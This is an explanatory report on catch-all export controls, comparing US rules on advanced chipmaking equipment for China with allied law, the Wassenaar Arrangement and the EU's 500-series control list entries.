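# Catch-all export controls in allied countries and the matching of US chip restrictions

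## What a catch-all control is and why chipmaking equipment raises the question

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most export controls apply to products described on a published list. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted product because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. Governments wrote these controls mainly to keep ordinary industrial goods out of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Since October 2022 the United States has also used one to keep unlisted goods out of China's most advanced chip factories, and it has pressed the allied countries that make chipmaking equipment to stop the same exports.

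### Lists, end uses and end users

Export control law deals mostly with dual-use items. The European Union's main law on the subject, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), defines these as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. That definition covers a great deal of ordinary industrial equipment, much of which needs no licence because the regulation requires one by default only for items in Annex I, the common EU list.

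Annex I is a list-based control, which covers products according to their technical characteristics, whoever buys them. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also describes two other types. An end-user control applies to named recipients. The main American example is the Entity List, a public register of companies and institutions that exporters may supply only under licence. An end-use control applies to an activity, such as building a missile, and can cover items that are not otherwise controlled.

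A list of controlled products gives the exporter a clear answer, but it can't tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one, and manufacturers can design products to fall just under its thresholds. A list of restricted buyers goes out of date. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, suggests that this affected sales by Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking tools. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam may have shifted some $900 million of sales away from Chinese firms already under US restriction, while about $2 billion went to other Chinese firms that were taking over the same work. The US did not restrict several of those other firms until December 2024.

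In theory, an end-use control avoids both problems, but someone has to know how the item will really be used. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, criticizes such controls for relying on the use the buyer declares. It favors technical thresholds, which do not require officials to prove what an exporter knew.

### How an unlisted product comes under control

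Suppose a European firm makes a corrosion-resistant pump that falls short of every threshold in Annex I. A dairy outside the EU can order it without a licence. If the order instead comes from a plant that builds missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, the pump is still unlisted, but Article 4 of the EU regulation covers unlisted items intended for producing such missiles.

If the firm knows about the missiles, perhaps because the customer's engineers asked how the pump handles rocket propellant, the knowledge trigger applies. The firm must notify its national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence. Other laws require the exporter to apply for a licence directly. EU countries may also adopt a stricter test that requires only grounds for suspicion.

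The inform trigger covers a firm that does not know an order is suspect. Suppose a trading company orders a pump for a customer it describes as a water utility, but an intelligence service finds out that the description is false. Once the authority tells the firm, the firm needs a licence. American lawyers speak of an exporter who "is informed". Officials can stop a single shipment this way without writing a new rule. But the EU text puts the duty on the exporter who has received the warning, so a competitor that has not been warned and does not know about the customer can still ship an identical pump.

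If the pump is going to a factory that makes chips for AI, neither trigger applies in most allied countries, because the law covers only weapons uses. CSIS attributes this to the multilateral agreements on which allied systems are based. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for instance, requires its members to control unlisted items that may be intended for delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, allied end-use controls cover only such weapons and certain military applications, with the EU as a possible exception. In addition to this condition, the weapons link, the law often requires that the destination be under an arms embargo when the use is a conventional military one. The US end-use control of October 2022 has no weapons link and applies to the production of advanced chips in China.

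### What a chip factory needs

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines print the patterns. Brainport Eindhoven, the development organisation for the Dutch region where the lithography company ASML is based, describes the process. Light passes through a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern, and optics shrink the pattern onto a photosensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the whole surface. The factory repeats this process 100 times or more to finish a chip. Other machines deposit material, etch it away, clean the wafer and inspect the result.

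How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics, through a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k stands for the rest of the process. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Immersion DUV machines add a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the maximum numerical aperture from 1 to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines reach only 0.55, but their wavelength is 13.5 nm. Dividing wavelength by numerical aperture gives about 143 nm for the best immersion machine and 25 nm for the best EUV machine, so with the same k, EUV prints features nearly six times finer.

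Chipmakers label each generation of chips, or "node", with a figure in nanometres. Smaller figures mean newer generations, but they are only a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, chipmakers use EUV for the most complex layers of 7, 5 and 3 nm chips. US rules set the threshold for logic chips, which do the computing, at around 16 nm, and have separate thresholds for memory chips. A factory that works beyond those thresholds is an advanced-node fab.

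China has never received an EUV machine from ASML, but a factory can make chips more advanced than 16 nm without one. It exposes the critical layers two, three or four times on an immersion machine, a method known as multi-patterning. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022. The method is expensive, and the institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40 to 50 percent above that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as 20 percent of the chips usable.

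The same machine can serve a plant that makes 28 nm chips for cars and a plant that makes AI processors. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls such equipment "node-agnostic", as opposed to equipment useful only for advanced chips. SMIC runs both kinds of plant. A list entry for a node-agnostic tool would require a licence for either plant, while an end-use control can apply only to the advanced one. This is why chipmaking equipment raises the catch-all question in a way that fighter engines, for example, do not.

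The distinction is hard to enforce, though. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The buyers were purportedly equipping older-generation factories, but the NXT:1980i can also make 7 nm chips.

Chipmakers still depend on the equipment manufacturer after they buy a machine. Lithography machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML's own staff often do it on site. Factories also buy spare parts, software and upgrades. For 2025 ASML reported €8.2 billion in sales of services and upgrades for machines already installed, a quarter of its total sales. A government that blocks new machines but allows servicing therefore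 lets existing factories keep running. Laws written for goods are also hard to apply to servicing, because an engineer's visit may involve no shipment. The European Union regulation treats repair and maintenance separately as "technical assistance", with its own conditions.

### Why governments care about the chips

Smaller features let a designer fit more transistors on a chip and get the same computing from less power and space. That matters in the data centres that train and run AI models, and in weapons, where size, weight and power are limited. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China's military has built its doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare around this kind of computing, and cites nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from that military in 2023 and 2024.

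Companies outside the traditional defence industry won most of those contracts. This supports the American view that commercial chips end up with the military, but it also makes a control that requires a weapons link hard to apply, because the seller of an etching machine can hardly know which wafers will go into weapons and which into civilian products. The committee acknowledges that weapons also contain plenty of older chips, so the node is a poor guide to military use. The case for controlling advanced-node fabs rests much more on what AI might do for an army than on tracing chips from a particular machine to a weapon.

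### Who makes the equipment

The committee estimates that five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American and together are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. ASML, in the Netherlands, has about 83 percent of the lithography market and is the only maker of EUV machines. Japan has Tokyo Electron, whose range overlaps heavily with Lam's and Applied's, as well as Nikon and Canon, which make lithography machines mostly for older nodes.

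Germany has a less visible role through Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML has told investors that without them it would effectively have to stop doing business. South Korea is a production hub for tools, and subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies make some of them. American parts also go into Dutch machines, such as the light sources that Cymer, in California, makes for ASML. Washington relies on such connections when it uses its foreign direct product rule to extend US licensing to foreign-made equipment.

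### The backfilling problem

If one supplier country bars a sale and a firm in another country fills the order, the Chinese factory still gets its machine, and only the company that obeyed the control loses out. Trade officials call this backfilling. CSIS judged in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace the barred American equipment alone, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Sales to China could also have funded the research that Dutch and Japanese firms needed to compete with American firms elsewhere. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that, according to CSIS's sources, included a commitment to prevent backfilling.

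American officials do not think this settled the matter. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other countries could not be allowed to undermine US controls by backfilling, and threatened to act alone. He did not say which controls the allies had failed to match. Van Gerven (*US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, 2025) suggested servicing as one possibility, since the Dutch government reportedly still permitted it.

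The best public figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from all five toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to Chinese firms under US restriction fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. Over the same period, the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron to such firms more than tripled. In 2024, ASML's sales to them were $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron's were $1.23 billion.

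Not all of that was backfilling. ASML has no serious American competitor in lithography, so most of its sales can't have replaced American ones. Washington also restricted more firms during the period, so existing customers were newly counted as restricted without buying anything extra. Tokyo Electron's sales are stronger evidence of backfilling because it competes directly with the American companies.

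China's own toolmakers can fill orders as well. They have begun to produce immersion DUV machines, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026), which relays a July report by the news site The Information. ASML still dominates that market, as a Reuters article carried by Euronext noted the same month. But any agreement among the suppliers becomes less effective as China makes more of its own equipment.

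For now the suppliers' choices still matter. Does allied law allow governments to control equipment, parts and servicing because an advanced-node fab will use them, without listing each item? If so, do those governments want to? CSIS concludes that missing legal powers alone cannot explain why allied controls differ from American ones, and that willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter. The Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act, a US bill that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill would also give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*.

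## What the US rules catch that a control list does not

Suppose the firm with the corrosion-resistant pump is American, and a Chinese factory that makes AI chips orders the pump. The pump isn't on any control list, and the firm has no reason to think anyone is building a weapon. The firm still needs a US licence to sell it to the factory, and the government will refuse the licence by default.

The rules behind this result belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The EAR apply to much more than the products on their Commerce Control List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, they cover everything in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. Unlisted items are labelled "EAR99" and usually need no licence, but they remain under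 US jurisdiction, so the bureau can restrict them if it decides that a particular use is dangerous.

### Factories that make advanced chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security made advanced chip production in China a controlled end use. The control is in section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. As amended to January 2025, the section requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility in China and that the facility produces advanced-node chips. The section sets no technical criteria for the item, so pumps, gases, screws and software all count.

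The test concerns the facility, not the particular order. If a facility runs an advanced line next to an older one, a pump for the older line needs a licence too. The rule does not cover packaging and testing unless they change the chip's technology level.

The rule covers Macau and the countries in the regulations' Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and with it Hong Kong. So US law also refers to an arms embargo here, but only to define which countries the rule covers. The rule applies even if the exporter knows of no military use.

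The thresholds for an advanced-node chip are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, here as of August 2026. A chip that meets any one test for its type is advanced:

| Type of chip | What it does | Advanced if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Computes | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND | Stores data without power | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | Holds data while a computer works | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

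Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat in it. The rule covers them at any node, so a chipmaker can't escape it by giving its process a larger node number. The limit on DRAM cell area is that of a square about 51 nm on each side. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a chip that let manufacturers stack several memory chips.

An exporter often can't tell which side of these lines a customer is on. The EAR treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so exporters can't avoid the rules by staying ignorant on purpose. Section 744.23 adds a stricter rule for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. If the exporter knows that such an item is going to a chip factory in China but not whether the factory is advanced, it still needs a licence. The pump maker's product is unlisted, so it can ship if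 it honestly can't tell what the factory makes.

Applications for Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial. Applications for factories in China whose owner is headquartered in the United States or a partner country get a presumption of approval, as long as Chinese owners do not hold a majority. If a foreign-made product does the same job and needs no licence under the section, the bureau drops the presumption of denial and decides case by case. An American pump maker can therefore cite an equivalent German pump when it applies for a licence, so a gap in allied controls also gives American firms a better claim to sell.

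### Factories that make chipmaking equipment

Section 744.23 also applies to China's own toolmakers, which matters more now that they have begun to produce immersion lithography machines. It requires a licence for items that will be used to develop or produce most kinds of chipmaking equipment in China, including components.

This part covers only items on the Commerce Control List, so it is an end-use control on listed items rather than a catch-all control. It would not require a licence to send the unlisted pump to a Chinese toolmaker. But the US list has many low-level entries that normally need no licence for China, and this part requires one for them.

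The bureau also covered indirect shipments through other countries. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send a listed sensor to Malaysia if it knows that another firm there will build the sensor into a subassembly for a Chinese toolmaker. The same is true if the toolmaker has its headquarters in China but builds the machine somewhere else.

### Servicing, and the link to weapons of mass destruction

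The rules described so far apply to items under US jurisdiction. But an American company might repair a foreign-made machine that the EAR do not cover. The United States addresses this case by regulating the person, under *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The section's basic prohibitions bar US persons from supporting nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons in the places it specifies, and from supporting certain military intelligence services. "Support" includes any service that the person knows may help. In October 2022 the bureau used the inform trigger to extend the section to chip factories. It notified every US person, in the text of the regulation, that certain work for Chinese chip production "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction and therefore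 needs a licence. That work includes shipping foreign-made items to Chinese-owned advanced-node fabs, and installing or repairing such items there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by arguing that chips and chipmaking equipment help China to modernise its military, including by developing weapons of mass destruction. It also pointed to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the bureau called advanced chips and the tools to make them critical for developing weapons of mass destruction.

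This differs greatly from an ordinary weapons catch-all, which requires someone to connect a particular customer to a particular programme. A technician who repairs an etching machine at an advanced-node fab needs a licence even if they know of no missile, and the bureau does not have to identify one. The bureau has replaced evidence about the customer with a general judgement about a technology and a country. "Could involve" is also a low standard. The judgement may well be right as a prediction about Chinese policy, but the same reasoning would justify controlling many other industries.

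Section 744.23 does not depend on this argument. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to list end uses that it considers a threat to national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports to them, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bureau could therefore name advanced chip production as the end use. The United States can use either this statute, which doesn't require a link to weapons, or a very generous reading of that link. An ally without such a statute would have to try the generous reading, which its own law may not allow.

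The limits on US persons have a large exception for individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a partner country, unless Chinese owners hold a majority of it. The limits still bind American companies themselves. But an American engineer employed by ASML can service a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under this section, provided the machine isn't subject to the EAR. The same engineer would need a licence if employed by a Chinese firm. Washington has left allied governments to regulate much of the servicing that allied companies do.

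### Named firms

To apply the Entity List, exporters only have to look up the buyer, without working out what a factory makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the list as covering entities whose activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, which requires no link to weapons. Each entry states which items need a licence.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 entities to the Entity List and marked nine of them "footnote 5". According to the bureau, the mark means that a government committee has found a firm to be involved in advanced-node chips, or at risk of becoming involved. The risk criterion is useful to officials because it lets them list a firm before it makes its first advanced wafer, while the main control in section 744.23 applies to a facility where advanced production already occurs.

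A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau tried to fix this with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November, and in November 2026 extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China.

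As of December 2026, the 50 percent rule is not in force, although the government's online text of Part 734 still included its wording in April. The Entity List applies automatically to a new subsidiary of a listed chipmaker only once the subsidiary is itself listed. Section 744.23 still covers the subsidiary's factory if the exporter knows that the factory is advanced, but the exporter again has to find out whether it is.

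### Foreign-made equipment

The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that never enter the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of that technology or software, or whose essential equipment is. This establishes only jurisdiction, so the exporter must still check whether the item, destination, end use and end user require a licence.

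The rule has several versions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced two of them. *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes one as aimed at the footnote 5 firms and the other at chipmaking equipment.

The footnote 5 version has the wider test. An etching machine built in South Korea and going to a footnote 5 firm falls under the EAR if it contains just one control chip from a factory in Taiwan that depends on US-designed equipment. Nearly all chips would meet this condition, because American companies supply so much of the world's chipmaking equipment. By April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also applied the test to any factory in China that produces advanced logic or DRAM chips, listed or not. It did not include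 NAND factories, although section 744.23 covers them. The United States exempts equipment from several allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the resulting licence requirement.

A separate calculation, called de minimis, measures how much controlled US content a foreign product has. For most destinations, including China, a product falls under the EAR if that content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, the limit is 10 percent. A €40 million machine with €8 million of controlled US parts has 20 percent controlled content, so it could normally go to China free of US rules.

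For many chipmaking tools, however, the bureau has cut the allowance to zero. Such a tool falls under the EAR if it contains a single US-origin chip of the specified kinds. This applies to shipments of the most advanced tools anywhere in China, but to a wider group of tools only when they are going to footnote 5 firms or to advanced logic or DRAM factories.

One class of deep ultraviolet lithography machine has its own zero threshold when the machine is meant for making advanced logic chips. This threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has it on an export control list. A catch-all control does not qualify for this exception, so if an ally restricted the same machine only because of its end use, the United States would still claim jurisdiction over it.

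Both December 2024 versions of these foreign-product rules apply only to equipment described in entries on the US control list. They don't cover a Dutch-made pump that fits no entry and has little or no American content, and neither does section 744.23. The United States therefore depends on allied governments to control such goods, more than the size of its rulebook might suggest.

### Acting on one firm, or on everyone

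Section 744.23 also has an inform trigger. The bureau can tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a certain end user because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will go to a restricted use. A designated senior official must approve the notice and may give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. For several kinds of notice, including those to US persons, the exporter must stop goods already in transit.

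Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it had received an "is informed" letter, which required it to seek licences to export its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. The general rule came about six weeks later.

The bureau can also notify everyone by amending the regulations, as it did for US persons, so that no competitor is free to fill the order just because it wasn't notified.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can also add new end uses quickly. On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau published the rule the day it took effect and is taking public comments afterwards. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super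 Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the aim was to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting the computing remotely. The rule covers listed chips, so it is not a catch-all control, but it too requires no link to weapons.

### What an ally would have to match

An ally doesn't need to copy all of this. To have the same effect on its own exporters, its law would have to provide five things:

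1. **Unlisted items.** A licence requirement for any goods, software or technology that the exporter knows an advanced-node fab will use, without evidence of a weapons programme.
2. **Servicing.** Control over repairs, spare parts and software updates for installed machines, including visits by engineers who bring nothing with them.
3. **Named firms.** A way to restrict a particular buyer publicly, so that exporters do not each have to work out what its factories make.
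4. **Toolmakers in China.** Control over parts for companies that build chipmaking equipment. These companies make no chips themselves, so a rule about chip factories alone would miss them.
5. **Countrywide reach.** A requirement that binds every exporter and covers every advanced-node fab in China, including ones that officials have not yet identified.

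## What the Wassenaar Arrangement allows and where it stops

The obvious place for allies to agree on such measures is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use items. Its members include the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment outside China: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Russia is also a member, but China and Taiwan are not.

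The arrangement replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee Western governments used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, COCOM's 17 members recognised that its East-West focus no longer made sense and ended it in March 1994. Negotiators, by then including Russia's, agreed on a successor in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The new group aimed to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and related technology anywhere, rather than to hold back one bloc.

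Members keep two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items, and agree to control everything on both. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each government writes them into national law and makes its own licensing decisions. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) records that Russia and Ukraine saw the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help select goods.

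One member's refusal does not bind the others. If the Dutch government denies a licence for a listed machine, Japan may still approve essentially the same sale. Japan would have to notify the other members, within 60 days, only if the machine were on one of the two shorter lists of "sensitive" items. The arrangement therefore informs other governments of some backfilling but doesn't prohibit it.

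### How an item gets listed

A member proposes an item, and specialists from the national governments discuss it in the Experts Group. The plenary, which includes every member, then decides. It normally meets once a year, in December, so a proposal that fails to win agreement usually waits another year. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders can't tell how long a proposal has been under discussion.

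The members have agreed on criteria for choosing which items to list (reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). A dual-use item should be a "major or key" element in making, using or improving military capabilities. The arrangement defines those capabilities by reference to its munitions list, so even the choice of dual-use items is tied to weapons. Members should also consider whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the group, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively.

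A lithography machine can meet these tests, although the test on outside supply gets harder to meet as Chinese companies start making immersion machines. A control on "anything an advanced-node fab will use" would fail the test of clear specification because it describes a customer and not an item.

After the plenary, governments still have to change their own law, which takes most of another year in the EU. The 2024 plenary met on December 4 and 5, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Commission adopted the resulting update to Annex I on September 8, 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object. The Commission published the update on November 14, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821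 for 2025* (2025), and it took effect the next day.

Even if nobody had objected, a machine that a member proposed for control in January 2024 could have come under EU-wide control only about 22 months later. By contrast, the American data centre rule of November 2026 took effect the day it was published.

### How one member can block a listing

All Wassenaar decisions require consensus. A member that dislikes a proposal only has to withhold its agreement, and the other 41 can't outvote it.

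The European Commission has blamed Russia for using this power. Its January 2024 factsheet (European Commission, 2024) said only that "certain members" were blocking decisions in the multilateral regimes, which are Wassenaar and its sister groups for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods. But the Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), dated the same day, has a section on Russia's impact on how the regimes work. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) says the regimes made few changes to their control lists in 2024 because members had difficulty agreeing "as a result of the behaviour of Russia" after its attack on Ukraine.

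*EU updates dual-use control list*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, says Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the Wassenaar list. *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), from the electronics trade publication EMSNow, calls progress "effectively stalled".

At their December 2025 plenary, members updated control list entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement mentions neither chipmaking equipment nor quantum computers. Members still seem able to agree on routine updates to the list, but not on the technologies that matter most in the dispute with China. Because the talks are confidential, there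 is no public record of Russia objecting to a particular chip tool.

South Korea is due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026. The arrangement had announced no result by December 5.

### The 2003 statement on unlisted items

Wassenaar also has a rule for goods on neither list. In 2003 its members adopted a *Statement of Understanding on Control of Non-Listed Dual-Use Items*, the closest thing the arrangement has to a common catch-all control. Members undertake to require a licence for an unlisted item when three conditions all hold: the item is or may be meant for a military end use, it is going to an arms-embargoed destination, and the authorities have told the exporter about the military use. It is hard to show that the corrosion-resistant pump ordered by a Chinese AI chip factory meets any of these conditions.

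Each member defines "military end use" for itself, but the statement suggests defining it as use "in conjunction with" an item on the country's military list. A pump for a tank engine easily fits that definition. A pump in a chip factory serves a machine that makes processors, which are commercial products. Some of those processors may end up in a missile, but it would be hard to argue that the pump is used in conjunction with the missile.

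A better argument for covering the pump is that the statement applies to items that "may be" intended for a military use, even "in part", and a large Chinese chipmaker may well have some military customers. A government could also adopt a wider definition than the suggested one, but it would be acting alone and would still need some reason to connect the factory with the military.

The arms embargo requirement is a bigger obstacle. The statement recognises United Nations embargoes and any regional embargo that binds the exporting country or that the country has chosen to follow. The United Nations has no arms embargo on China, which could veto one as a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States has its own embargo, but that is a national measure, so it doesn't count for a Japanese exporter. European governments declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, and whether it activates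 the EU's military end-use clause depends on EU law. Unless a government is bound by a regional embargo or has chosen to follow one, the statement doesn't require it to control exports of unlisted items to China, even for military use.

The licence requirement begins when the authorities inform the exporter (an "inform trigger"). An exporter that is aware of a military use must notify the authorities, who decide whether a licence is "expedient". A firm that only suspects such a use has no duty to report it. To apply this to chip factories, officials would have to identify the plants that matter and then inform their suppliers one by one. Under the American rule, every exporter that knows the factory is advanced needs a licence from the start.

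The statement also covers only transfers of items, so it does not apply to an engineer who repairs an installed machine without bringing parts, software or technical information.

The drafters were concerned about ordinary trucks or radios reaching an army that other countries had agreed not to arm. The conditions suit that purpose because they keep the burden on exporters small and limit the control to places that governments have already publicly identified as dangerous. They are poorly suited to exports to a commercial factory in a country with which every member trades heavily.

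### Whether Wassenaar forbids going further

The 2003 statement sets a minimum. In it, members reserve the right to restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy", taking the arrangement's principles and objectives into consideration. CSIS traces the weapons link in allied law to multilateral agreements, of which this statement is a good example. The statement explains why governments wrote the link into their laws but doesn't require them to keep it.

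The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text of 1996 could be used to argue that an American-style control violates the arrangement. The text rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states" and interference with genuine civilian trade. An American-style control applies to a short list of countries and stops sales to factories whose customers are largely civilian. National measures are also supposed to take the arrangement's principles into consideration.

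The argument is weak as a reading of the text. The sentence is about the arrangement, and the same document lets each member decide whether to transfer or refuse an item. Taking a principle into consideration also requires much less than obeying it. The founding text does not treat all countries alike, since one of its aims is to keep sensitive items from military end uses where "the behaviour of a state" causes members serious concern. The United States has remained a member since it introduced its chip factory controls in 2022.

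The sentence does limit what members can do collectively. They could hardly adopt a Wassenaar control that named China, and even a neutrally worded control on advanced chip production would need Russia's agreement.

It also gives critics a standard to quote. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technology highlighted many states' criticism of the regimes and of national export controls. A government that cares about such criticism will prefer a control that formally applies to every destination.

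### Wassenaar minus one

If 41 members support a new list entry and one blocks it, the entry stays off the Wassenaar list, but each of the 41 can still adopt it in national law. Specialists call this "Wassenaar minus one". Usually only some of the supporters adopt the entry. Those that do keep the negotiated technical wording, so their exporters face the same thresholds.

In Europe, individual countries acted first. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as having adopted national control lists for emerging technologies, which may differ in wording and coverage. The European Commission worried that these lists would create a patchwork of controls inside the single market. In January 2024 it proposed adding items blocked at Wassenaar to Annex I instead, so that the same controls would apply in all 27 EU countries.

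The European Commission did not clearly have the legal power to add items to Annex I, the EU's control list, that no regime had adopted. Article 17 of the EU regulation lets the Commission update the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. On a narrow reading, this covers only items that a regime has adopted, which would in effect give Russia a say over the EU's own list. In 2024 the Council of the European Union invited the Commission to analyse a wider reading, under which it could add items "temporarily" to reflect commitments that the member states had accepted within the regimes.

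The Commission then took the wider reading. Its 2025 memorandum reports that the member states told the Commission on May 23 that year that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The memorandum says Article 17 covers such commitments even if the arrangement has not yet added the items to its own list.

The wording gives this some support, because it refers to what states have accepted, not what a regime has decided. Still, it is odd to treat a promise that EU governments made outside Wassenaar as a Wassenaar commitment. Cyprus, the only EU country outside the arrangement, can't have made such a commitment as a member. The regulation has no expiry date, although the Council used the word "temporarily". The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which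 is Annex I, still opens with the statement that it implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls".

The memorandum confirms the method without naming the items. Their numbers identify them: according to Hogan Lovells, the EU created a "500 series" for entries without multilateral agreement. A Commission presentation, *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, shows several of these:

| Entry | What it covers |
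|---|---|
| 3B501.f.4 | Lithography machines with a wavelength below 193 nm, or with one of 193 nm or more if they can print features of 45 nm or less and have an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers and their components, with limits based on the number of qubits and the error rate of a basic operation |
| 3A504 | Cooling systems for quantum computers, including those that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours |

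Overlay measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern over one it has already printed, which matters a great deal for multi-patterning. The presentation illustrates the lithography entry with ASML's deep ultraviolet equipment. So the 2025 update put chip and quantum items on the common EU list without Wassenaar's agreement, including some of the machines at the centre of the dispute with China.

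The European Commission used its Article 17 power again in 2026 to update the EU control list. The update, which took effect on November 20, also included additional commitments by member states within Wassenaar, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September. It expanded entry 3B501 to more equipment for EUV lithography and masks, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by AEB, which sells export compliance software. In July, the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) had described this use of Article 17 as an ordinary part of keeping the list up to date and argued for extending the power by five years. The United Kingdom has copied the approach, with similar 500-series entries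 from December 2025.

The workaround avoids Russia's veto but still depends on consensus among a smaller group. The Commission relied on commitments that every EU government had accepted, so a single government could probably have blocked the 2025 update.

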